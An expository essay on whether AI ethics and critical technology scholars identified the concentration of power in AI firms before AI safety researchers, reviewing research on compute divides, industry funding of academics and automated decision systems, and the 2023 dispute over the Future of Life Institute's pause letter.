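# AI ethics scholarship's prior claim on the problem of concentrated AI power

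## The two research communities and the four questions in dispute

In debates about artificial intelligence, concentration of power means a shift of economic, political, military or informational control to a few people or organisations. Two research communities write about it. AI ethics studies the harms and injustices that arise as firms and governments build and use AI systems. AI safety studies how to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI systems become more capable. AI ethics researchers and critics of the technology industry in law and the social sciences argue that the growing power of AI firms was their central concern years before safety researchers took it up. Some add that safety researchers renamed the older work without crediting it. Safety researchers reply that they had their own earlier line of thought, and that they study different mechanisms over a different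 time horizon.

### Who works in each field, and where they publish

The two main AI ethics conferences, on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 1,770 papers in the proceedings of both up to July 2025. The field's concerns are older. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace them to a long tradition of research on the social effects of algorithms, which gained momentum once working systems began to do visible, documented harm. Discrimination is still the largest subject, including biased automated decisions, poor measures of fairness, and skewed training data.

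A paper on biased loan decisions does not necessarily examine the power of the lender, or of the company that sold the lender its software. To find work on that power, one must also look to critical technology research, a looser body of work from the social sciences, law and activism on who owns, funds and benefits from technology. It has no founding date, but the philosopher Seth Lazar points back to Roger Clarke on "dataveillance" in 1988, Helen Nissenbaum on diffuse accountability in 1996 and Danielle Citron on automated power without due process in 2008. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) also lists scholars, including Julie Cohen, Kate Crawford and Carissa Véliz, who between 2018 and 2021 urged their colleagues to analyse the power relations AI creates, and not only ask how to make it fair or beneficial. A count of FAccT and AIES papers will miss much of this writing, and Gyevnár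 and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection leaves out legal and philosophical work published elsewhere.

AI safety took a different path from AI ethics, though Bo and colleagues date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s. They trace AI safety to the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) on existential risk, the danger that a machine of general intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The field's first concern was alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to combine an earlier survey with papers from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and institutes to assemble 1,780 safety papers for comparison. They left out blog posts, although safety researchers often share their newest work in preprints and on forums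 such as LessWrong. Tracing credit in this field therefore requires reading much informal writing that no referee has checked for missing references.

The same list of laboratories partly shows who pays for the research. It includes Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, so some of the companies whose power is at issue employ people to study the dangers of AI. It also includes a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, as well as university centres and non-profit groups. Critics have concentrated on the field's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Bo and colleagues report that these critics believe the connection made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. A conference does not show who funds its researchers the way a laboratory's website does. An author at FAccT may be paid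 by a university, a charity or a technology company, so corporate money does not cleanly separate the two fields.

### Why the labels are rough

Some researchers, including Lazar and Kasirzadeh, belong to both communities. Bo and colleagues name these two among the scholars who have tried to map the gap and close it. In their own survey, Bo and colleagues replaced the two labels with four and asked 93 researchers to choose among them. Of these, 32 called their work technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. Most came through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name refers to both safety and ethics. A governance researcher who studies the market for computer chips could belong to either of the original two communities, or to neither.

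Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, turn this into a general argument. They describe AI ethics and AI safety as "overlapping communities", each falsely stereotyped, and cite empirical evidence that opinion about AI is too varied for one dividing line. They warn that accepting such a division anyway leads to what political scientists call sorting, in which people with mixed views drift to one side or the other. Stereotypes then become easier to hold, and few people remain who can surprise their own side by agreeing with the other.

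They aim to reconcile the two communities, but that does not settle the complaint about credit, because one author can take another's idea without credit even when their colleagues are on good terms. Their argument does, however, shift attention from the field to individual texts. Omitting a citation is something a particular author does, so the charge has to be established text by text, and one careless paper is not enough to establish it against AI safety as a whole.

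### Two senses of power

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "power", which has at least two senses. Lazar separates *power to*, the ability to get things done, from *power over*, a relation between two parties. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do. She may affect his interests directly, change his options, or influence his beliefs and desires. Lazar observes that most scholars who write about AI and power mean *power over*.

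Suppose a small weather company buys an AI model that lets it forecast storms two days earlier. It has gained power to do something. But the national weather service has an equally good model and gives its forecasts away, so a farmer who dislikes the company's terms can go elsewhere, and the company can't force anyone to do anything. If the public service closed, and ports, airlines and insurers came to depend on the company's forecasts, the company could set the price and decide who gets a warning. It would then have gained power over other people, even though its model was no better than before.

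Lazar measures A's power over B by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life A can reach) and its concentration, by which he means the number of people under A's power. A platform that moves each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one of them, yet it may have a great deal over the electorate in a close election. He attributes power only to agents, such as people, companies and perhaps some AI systems, and treats social structures as sources of that power. Other theorists say that structures have power themselves. This disagreement matters for gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, because that could happen with nobody in command.

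Stead and Hobbs, two AI governance researchers, define power more broadly in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone within a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance". Weber's definition requires a relationship and an opponent who might resist, while the word "including" extends the adapted version to outcomes that nobody opposes. Read literally, it covers both of Lazar's senses, so readers have to check which one a given warning about AI refers to.

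Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme case: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Gaining power and using it against others are separate steps. A study of how a few firms came to own the data centres mainly concerns the first condition, while a warning about a ruler whom nobody can ever remove mainly concerns the third. Much of the disagreement between the communities is about whether two such texts describe the same phenomenon.

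### What the renaming charge has to show

The two complaints in this dispute need different evidence. The priority claim is that AI ethics and critical technology researchers were the first to identify AI-driven concentration of power. It depends on the dates and contents of the work, and it could be true even if nobody behaved badly. The renaming charge is that safety researchers presented that earlier work under new names without credit. It depends on how those researchers acted, and it holds only if the answer to each of four questions is yes.

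1. Did the earlier work come first?
2. Do both literatures describe the same phenomenon?
3. Did the later authors know the earlier work, or should they have known it?
4. Did they fail to acknowledge it?

The priority claim needs only the first two.

Academics have fought for centuries over who had an idea first, and the American sociologist Robert Merton collected some of their quarrels in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Lester Ward complained that a colleague's big book on sociology repeated what Ward and a friend had been saying for years, in wording chosen to look new. Gaetano Mosca accused Vilfredo Pareto of taking his theory of the "political class" and renaming it the "elite". Jacob Moreno complained that the circle around Kurt Lewin took over his ideas on group dynamics and cited only one another. Mosca recognized that his case was hard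 to prove, because in the social sciences the concept matters more than the form, and anyone can repeat a concept in different words. It can also be hard to tell when a familiar word such as "power" is being used for a new idea.

Merton was more interested in how often people make the same discovery without copying each other. He called these discoveries "multiples", whether they were made at about the same time or years apart, and he thought the history of science held thousands. He thought they happen because knowledge and tools accumulate until a discovery is within reach, and then a social need, or some development inside the science, turns many people's attention to the same problem. A multiple can also be a rediscovery, where someone publishes an idea, nobody notices, and a later researcher finds it again. In 1961 he had gone further and treated discoveries made only once as the odd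 cases that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, quotes the passage.

Recent data support the core of this claim. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference in later citations, and treated such papers as equivalent discoveries. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, though their distribution is long-tailed and does not fit Merton's Poisson model.

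Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Two groups of researchers could look at facts like these and arrive at the same worry without reading each other. This makes independent discovery plausible but doesn't show that it happened, and the explanation is weaker for texts written before the concentration was so obvious.

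An independent rediscovery meets three of the four conditions: the earlier work came first, the phenomenon is the same, and the later author does not acknowledge the earlier work. It fails the fourth, knowledge, because the later author has never read that work. A missing citation therefore proves little by itself, since it looks the same whether or not the author borrowed, and the charge then depends on whether the author *should* have known.

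The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, another of the angry scholars Merton cites, thought that most of the supposed discoverers in his field were ignorant and only a small fraction were deliberate plagiarists. Many had come from other disciplines and had not checked what was already known. He was accusing them of negligence, which is a milder charge than theft. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how such negligence could arise in AI research, where the two communities share venues but keep separate agendas, and one "rediscovers" the other's concepts without citing it. They also allow that people may invoke the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover while changing nothing in their own work. The duty to know earlier work is stronger when that work was prominent and close to the later author's subject. Once a critic has pointed an author to it, the author cannot plead ignorance in the next paper.

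Sincere denials do not settle the matter either, because people can forget having met an idea and later take it for a new one, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Merton tells of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, whose 1956 textbook numbered its tables by the page they were on. An economist wrote to him that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that he was almost certain he had the handbook in his office, a gift from his predecessor. He could not recall opening it but thought he might well have. When an author cannot tell whether he borrowed an idea, outsiders have to rely on evidence such as earlier citations, shared conferences and correspondence.

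Scholars can also leave work they know unacknowledged for innocent reasons. Some ideas become so common that people stop citing their source, as happened with Watson and Crick's double helix. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" and thought it more common in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. It is a weak defence against a charge of renaming, though, because an idea that has become widely known usually keeps its old name.

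We also can't judge who is right from how heated the dispute is. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, cases in which researchers independently made the same discovery. Fights over priority followed 92 per cent of those before 1700 and 33 per cent of those in the first half of the twentieth century. Merton attributed these fights to researchers' desire for recognition from their peers, which he argued assures them that their work was worth doing, rather than to vanity. He also noticed that the accused often answer by citing a still earlier precedent, which may deprive the accuser of priority but doesn't settle whether anyone borrowed.

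### The dispute in dates

Lazar and Bo and colleagues supply most of the dates up to 2025.

- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues publish an early paper on AI alignment.
- 2018: FAccT and AIES begin, and several scholars of technology call for a turn to questions of power.
- 2021: Crawford and Véliz add to the writing on AI and power.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause in training frontier AI systems, and AI ethics researchers object.
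- 2024: Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticise the ties between AI safety and effective altruism.
- 2025: Jan Kulveit and colleagues publish on gradual disempowerment.
- 2026: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh publish their map of the two fields, and Stead and Hobbs their definition of extreme power concentration.

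## What AI ethics and critical researchers wrote about the power of AI firms before 2024

The priority claim rests mainly on texts that appeared between 2019 and 2023. Their authors include computer scientists, a linguist, a business-school researcher and several people who had worked at Google. The main texts are described below in order of date.

- 2019: The technology news site VentureBeat runs a series called "Power in AI". Its article on ethics argues that power lies beneath every dispute about AI ethics but is rarely the direct subject.
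- December 2019: *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) examines how political and other social values enter the research field itself, with deep learning as the main example.
- 2020: Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher, urges readers of *Nature* to ask how an AI application shifts power instead of asking whether it is fair.
- September 2020: Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.
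- October 2020: Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measure how far large companies and elite universities have crowded others out of AI research.
- March 2021: Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, set out the costs of ever larger language models and who bears them.
- 2021: Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* deals with the raw materials, energy and labour behind AI systems.
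- June 2021: Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, conclude from 100 influential papers that the field's values favour people who are already powerful.
- November 2021: Meredith Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* describes how technology companies came to dominate academic AI research.
- April 2023: Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue in *Confronting Tech Power* that AI is at bottom a matter of power gathering in the largest technology companies.
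- May 2023: Rachel Thomas (2023), in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, publishes an edited version of a talk she gave in late 2021.

All of these texts came out more than a year before Jan Kulveit and colleagues published on gradual disempowerment in 2025. The case for a prior claim is much stronger when the texts are read together, because together they explain how AI firms gain power. The dates alone would be weak evidence, since "power" is a common word. The firms own what it takes to build leading systems, they pay many of the researchers who might criticise them, and their products take over decisions that other people used to make.

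### Why few organisations can build leading AI systems

Ahmed and Wahed begin their account in 2012. Until then, most AI researchers used the same general-purpose processors and competed mainly on the quality of their ideas. That year, a neural network trained on graphics processors won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, which surprised most of the field. The method, deep learning, improved with more data and computing power. The computing power behind the best-known AI systems, which had doubled about every two years, began to double every 3.4 months. Groups without specialised hardware were at a disadvantage however good their ideas were.

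Large technology companies had an advantage in deep learning because they could buy or design the chips, held large private collections of data, and could outbid universities for the few people who knew how to make it work. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that DeepMind spent $35 million on training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The entire annual budget of the world's largest robotics laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon University, was $90 million. Ahmed and Wahed also cite a count of 180 professors whom companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Elite universities could still offer their scientists' expertise in exchange for a company's computers and data, but lower-ranked universities had much less to offer.

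To test this account, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They estimated how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at the ten AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. They based the estimate on the other 47 conferences, which covered areas of computer science that the events of 2012 had hardly affected. Using a method called generalised synthetic control, they found a weighted combination of those conferences that closely tracked the AI conferences before 2012, then projected it forward. They calculated the effect of deep learning as the number of papers each kind of organisation actually published minus the projected number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years after 2012.

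| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Large companies in other industries | no clear change |
| All companies except the ten largest in technology | +20 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

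The first figure is very large, given that these 46 companies had averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. Most of the growth in corporate papers was joint work with universities. Companies added about 41 joint papers per conference per year and only eight of their own. They added about six times as many joint papers with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301 to 500. Microsoft published more papers at the leading AI conferences over the two decades than all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in the United States combined.

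The result survives several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they moved the assumed date of the shock to 2009 or looked for the same effect in software engineering. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51 to 200 still lost ground. The evidence linking the result to computing power is less direct. It rests partly on word counts, which show companies writing more about graphics processors and deep learning while lower-ranked universities kept to older methods that need less computing power. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide only partly to computing power.

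Conference papers are also only indirect evidence of power in the sense that matters here, because a company that publishes forty more of them has not made anybody do anything. Ahmed and Wahed argue that whoever dominates the main conferences will shape the direction of research, but they also say that nobody yet had concrete evidence of how the industry's larger presence would affect the field. They established that the means of doing advanced AI research were becoming concentrated in fewer organizations. In Stead and Hobbs's terms, that finding concerns how an actor acquires power rather than how the actor uses it.

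The paper's sources are evidence against a neat division between the two communities. Ahmed worked at a business school and wrote chiefly for economists of innovation. The opening quotation is a 2019 complaint by Yoshua Bengio that power, expertise and data are in the hands of a few companies. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning who has since become one of the best-known advocates of AI safety. The figures on computing power come from a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, and Amodei had already co-written an early paper on alignment. Critics of the industry were early to treat these facts as a problem of unequal power, but others had noticed them too.

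AI ethics researchers took up the finding quickly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarised a VentureBeat article by Khari Johnson with a headline about a "compute divide" concentrating power. The summary highlighted a proposal for a public computing cloud and a national store of shared data, so that researchers outside the richest institutions could take part. Ahmed and Wahed had pointed to a similar remedy, a "national research cloud".

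By 2023 critics had extended the argument from research papers to markets. In the AI Now Institute's account, technology companies saw around 2012 that more data and more computers could improve existing algorithms, and moved quickly to secure the advantages they already had. The belief that bigger models are better then suited them, because they controlled the data, the computers, the skilled staff and the routes to paying customers. A start-up could still build a good model, but it would probably have to rent computing power from a competitor or accept that competitor's investment. Also in 2023, David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that "open" AI, meaning models whose makers let others download and reuse them, does little to spread power because few people outside large companies can afford to build such a model from scratch or run it for millions of users.

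Meanwhile, researchers had continued to move into industry. The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields from universities in the United States and Canada who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 70 per cent in 2020. Ahmed, Wahed and the economist Neil Thompson published these figures in *Science* in 2023, and *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) reports them.

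### Power in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*

The best-known text on the list is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. They discussed power mostly in terms of who is harmed by large models and who benefits. They referred back to the paper in a 2023 statement on the harms of AI, including concentrated power.

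Bender and colleagues' section on costs comes closest to the argument about scarce resources. They cite earlier estimates that one method of building a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person, and that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 could cost $150,000 in computing. They also relay a call for governments to invest in computing clouds to give researchers fairer access. They write that large models doubly punish marginalised communities, which are the least likely to benefit from the models and the most likely to suffer from climate change. They add that most language technology serves people who already have the most privilege.

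Internet access is uneven, and the ways developers collect and filter training data narrow the range of voices further. Bender and colleagues conclude that the views of dominant groups, including racist and misogynistic views, are over-represented in what a model learns, and that the model can then amplify them.

Bender and colleagues don't offer a theory of how a few companies gain control. They name Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as the makers of the largest models to show how fast models were growing. Their abstract recommends weighing environmental and financial costs first, curating and documenting data carefully, assessing in advance whether a project fits its goals and the values of those it affects, and pursuing research that doesn't depend on ever larger models. None of these recommendations concerns competition, ownership or the political influence of AI firms, and the introduction's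 preview of the later sections includes no argument about these topics either. The paper is a sound source on unequal access to computing power and the unequal distribution of costs and benefits, but Ahmed and Wahed's work from five months earlier is a stronger source for the claim that AI concentrates power in a few firms.

Most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* has less to do with corporate power than what happened to Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it. According to the Science for the People article *Stochastic Parrots*, Google dismissed her as co-director of its ethics team after she refused to take her name off the paper. The dismissal came nine days before the conference accepted the paper.

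### How company money can weaken independent criticism

Most academics, unlike Gebru, don't work for an AI company, so these companies can't fire them. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, had already described how companies can influence academics less visibly, through research funding. A university researcher needs grants to pay students and run experiments. If a company is a major source of grants, the researcher has a reason to propose projects it will like. The company then chooses among the proposals, and researchers whose questions suit it get more students, publications and invitations to speak. Over the years, the field drifts towards those questions, even if everyone in it is honest and the company never asks for anything in return.

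Their model was the tobacco industry. In 1954, American cigarette companies responded to evidence on lung cancer with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who guard public health. They then set up a research council that by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who controlled funding refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 court case, jurors heard a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported, as evidence that the industry had acted responsibly.

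Abdalla and Abdalla then looked for the same conditions in AI. They listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at four universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and searched published CVs and websites for money from any of 14 companies, including OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received grants or awards from these companies. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent). It rose to 32 of 33 when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships.

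In the same tables, 48 of 83 professors who work on AI of any kind had received company money, which is also 58 per cent. Companies were therefore paying AI ethics researchers about as often as other AI researchers, and the counts are no evidence that companies singled out their likely critics. A third of the ethics group had too little information online to classify. In the figure of 32 in 33, a student internship counts the same as a large grant. The four universities are among the richest in the world, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising the results.

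They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on the social effects of AI. Of the 17 articles they found, ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. Google sponsored the FAccT conference in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two of them. At NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had at least one organiser with a present or recent tie to the companies.

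These findings show that the companies had the opportunity to influence research. It is harder to tell whether they used it, or whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent, since historians learned what the tobacco companies wanted only after lawsuits forced the release of internal documents. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) contains a related objection that all these studies reduce influence to the share of papers on a given topic with company authors, and that none of them links what papers contain to who cites them. Mohamed Abdalla is a counterexample to the idea that industry ties prevent criticism. He had a tie by his own broadest measure, having interned at Google and received money from an institute that gets about a third of its funds from industry, but he still wrote the paper.

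The evidence that companies steer research is better for work done by their own scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a Reuters report on internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain subjects. They worry that academics who collaborate with those scientists inherit the same restrictions. They also point to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 to study good practice. The human rights group Access Now later left the partnership, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

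*The Grey Hoodie Project* both supports and weakens the priority claim. It described research capture in 2020 and was presented at a leading AI ethics conference the following spring, but the field it described as too close to the companies was AI ethics itself. Abdalla and Abdalla thought that much work on fairness had accepted the industry's view that better technology can solve social problems, and that opposing views were probably a minority. VentureBeat had made a similar complaint in 2019, when it called power the neglected subject of AI ethics. Both texts support the claim that somebody in or near the field saw the problem early. They don't show that the field as a whole treated it as central, which would have to be checked with publication counts.

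Whittaker's 2021 essay extended the argument beyond grants. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues draw on it to describe how joint appointments, under which a professor also works for a company, affect what departments value, what they study and how well professors mentor their students. They also cite her for the point that AI researchers often overlook companies' influence because it is everywhere. That influence has not receded since, and by their count seven of the twelve members of the NeurIPS board had corporate affiliations in 2025.

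### What AI researchers said they valued

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for the beliefs of machine learning researchers in the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented a property of the work as desirable. They annotated over 3,500 sentences and compiled a list of 59 values.

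Performance was praised in 96 per cent of the papers, the ability to generalise to new cases in 89 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 98 per cent did not mention possible harm. Corporate authorship rose from 24 to 55 per cent of papers over the same ten years. For the largest companies, Birhane and colleagues report a rise from 21 to 66 per cent, but they describe this once as a share of the corporate ties and once as a share of all the papers. The authorship figures that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues take from the study, 13 per cent in the earlier years and 47 per cent in the later ones, are safer to use.

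The counting was careful for work of this kind, but it involved judgement. When two people annotated the same paper for values, they agreed 87 per cent of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). They agreed much more closely on how the values ranked. The sample was small, and it was deliberately unrepresentative because the team wanted papers that other researchers admire and imitate.

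From all this they concluded that the field defines its favourite values in ways that centralise power. By this they mean that research disproportionately benefits and empowers those who are already powerful, and neglects the least advantaged. That is a wider idea than a few organisations gaining control. A technology that helped all large employers at the expense of their workers would centralise power in this sense, even if the number of employers stayed the same or grew. The AI Now Institute later connected the two ideas, arguing that if researchers prize performance and use a system's scale as a stand-in for it, they reward what the largest companies are best placed to supply.

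Birhane had stated the narrower idea more openly in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2022), which she submitted in October 2021. The thesis included an earlier version of the study in a chapter whose title described AI as moving from simulating intelligence to "Consolidating Financial Empire". Birhane wrote in the thesis that people at the margins of society are harmed most when algorithmic systems fail, while those who create the systems, predominantly big technology corporations and elite universities, gain most.

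### How AI systems move decisions away from the people they affect

The power of a company that builds AI matters largely because people have to live with its products. In 2020 Kalluri asked how an AI system shifts power, a question about what happens when an organisation puts a system to use. Much research on fairness at the time compared error rates. In one well-known audit, IBM's facial recognition software was right 99.7 per cent of the time for light-skinned men and 65 per cent of the time for dark-skinned women. A company can close that gap with better data, but equal accuracy doesn't help protesters if the police use the improved software to identify them.

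Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gives the most detailed account of how the shift happens. Her essay came out after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, but a slide from the earlier talk already lists the ways AI can centralise power.

She begins with people losing any way to object. An American state introduced an algorithm to decide how much home care sick people should receive, and a fault in the code cut the care of people with cerebral palsy. Tammy Dobbs, who needed help to get out of bed in the morning, was one of those who lost care. Officials told her only that this was what the algorithm had determined, and it took a long court case to reveal the error. In France an algorithm made at least 60,000 mistakes over food benefits. One woman's case manager agreed that she was entitled to the money but could only pass on the algorithm's result,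 where an official could once have corrected the mistake on the spot.

Automation also makes it easier to exercise power over many more people. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to claim, often falsely, that people on welfare had been overpaid. The government had issued about 20,000 overpayment debts a year under an earlier process that relied more on staff, and automation raised that to 20,000 a week. In Lazar's terms, the government's power over any single claimant may not have changed much, but it could now use that power against fifty times as many people in the same period. To contest a debt, a claimant needed documents that most people didn't have.

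It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible. When a journalist questioned the creator of the home care algorithm, who was earning royalties through a private company, he said that the company had no duty to explain its decisions and blamed policymakers. The policymakers could have blamed whoever installed the software. Thomas adds that errors can reinforce themselves, because a system's decisions help produce the data that developers later use to train it. The people affected usually notice first. In Myanmar, people warned Facebook executives from 2013 that others were using the platform to incite violence against an ethnic minority, but at the start of 2015 the company had only two contractors who spoke Burmese.

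These cases show decisions moving away from patients, claimants and front-line officials, but not always to AI firms. The Australian government ran Robodebt, and the facial recognition cases concern the police. Facebook held the power itself in Myanmar. The home care case involves a private seller, but a public body that can inspect, change or drop a program remains in charge of it. The software's maker gains power over people only if the public body depends on it, for example because the body no longer has staff who could do the work without the program or has no right to see the code. Thomas doesn't examine this dependence closely. Her remedies (timely appeals, systems that people can contest, and a real say for those affected) would restrain a government as much as a company.

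For workers, the argument concerns the tools that employers choose. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, among other works, on the damage AI does to labour rights and the energy and raw materials it consumes. A manager who installs software to set shifts or measure output takes decisions away from the people doing the job. If the same few suppliers sell that software to a whole industry, they gain some influence over its managers too.

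### How AI Now restated the case in 2025

The AI Now Institute brought these arguments together in *Artificial Power* (2025). The report is too late to count towards priority, but it presents its main thesis as a continuation of the institute's 2023 report and tests it against events since then. At the beginning of 2023, new companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection seemed likely to disrupt the market. Two years later, the institute listed the leading players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had succeeded with money from Microsoft and Anthropic with money from Amazon, companies they might have displaced.

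The report also partly explains how using AI can lead to depending on its maker. It notes that cloud companies automatically upgrade business customers to software with new AI features and then raise the price. These customers never decided to buy AI, and they would have to change most of their office software to avoid paying for it. The report finds that the cloud companies are well placed even if demand for AI disappoints, because they profit from data centre construction either way.

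Its largest addition concerns the state, whereas the earlier texts were mainly about universities, markets and automated decisions. In 2025 the institute warned that technology leaders were using AI to justify breaking up parts of the American federal government and seizing citizens' data. It cited the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, as an example. It also argued that talk of an imminent artificial general intelligence helped the companies by making their plans look inevitable. This is much closer to safety researchers' current worry about political control, though the institute was describing people who already held power and not a future seizure of it.

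The restatement's claim that AI was a bubble, with no profitable uses in sight and no consistent revenue, now looks weaker. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*, reported from a single source that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that amount by the end of July. The company may still be losing money, but the institute had described the industry's power as inflated and easy to disrupt partly because its finances looked so weak. If the revenue figure is accurate, the companies' power is less fragile than the institute thought, which strengthens its older argument about concentration.

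## The charge that safety researchers renamed the work without credit

The quarrel over credit became public in the last week of March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter opened by warning that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. It cited twelve works in support, listed alphabetically, with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* first.

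In the episode that started the dispute, a safety organisation did cite the earlier work. The researchers it cited were angry anyway, because they thought the organisation had used their names and left out their subject.

### What the authors of *Stochastic Parrots* answered

Their reply came on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after losing her job at Google. Time reports that she says Google fired her and that Google says she resigned. The statement named three continuing harms that the letter did not address. First, companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale for the profit of a handful of firms. Second, synthetic media were spreading everywhere. The third harm was "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people", which DAIR said made social inequities worse.

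They agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, and pointed out that they had proposed these in their 2021 paper. In the statement, they did not claim to have been first to raise the problem of concentrated power.

It was mostly fair to say that the letter ignored concentrated power. The institute wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and it asked for liability rules, independent audits, new regulators and institutions to cope with disruption to democracy. In their statement, the critics agreed with the line about tech leaders and added that academics funded mostly by Silicon Valley shouldn't decide either. But the institute didn't describe in the letter how a few companies had come to control the technology, or treat that control as an existing harm.

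Emily Bender had been blunter on Twitter two days earlier. Kahn (2023) quoted her comments in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a report for Fortune. Bender wrote that she and her colleagues had produced "a whole paper" in late 2020 on the dangers of rushing towards ever larger language models. "But the risks and harms have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'", she wrote, but about "concentration of power in the hands of people", reproducing systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

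Read as a claim to have identified the problem of concentrated power first, this goes further than Bender and colleagues' paper, which did not explain how a few firms gain control. Somebody who cited the paper in 2023 without mentioning corporate power was not necessarily suppressing its argument. The institute's list included neither Ahmed and Wahed nor Whittaker, who had written about that power directly.

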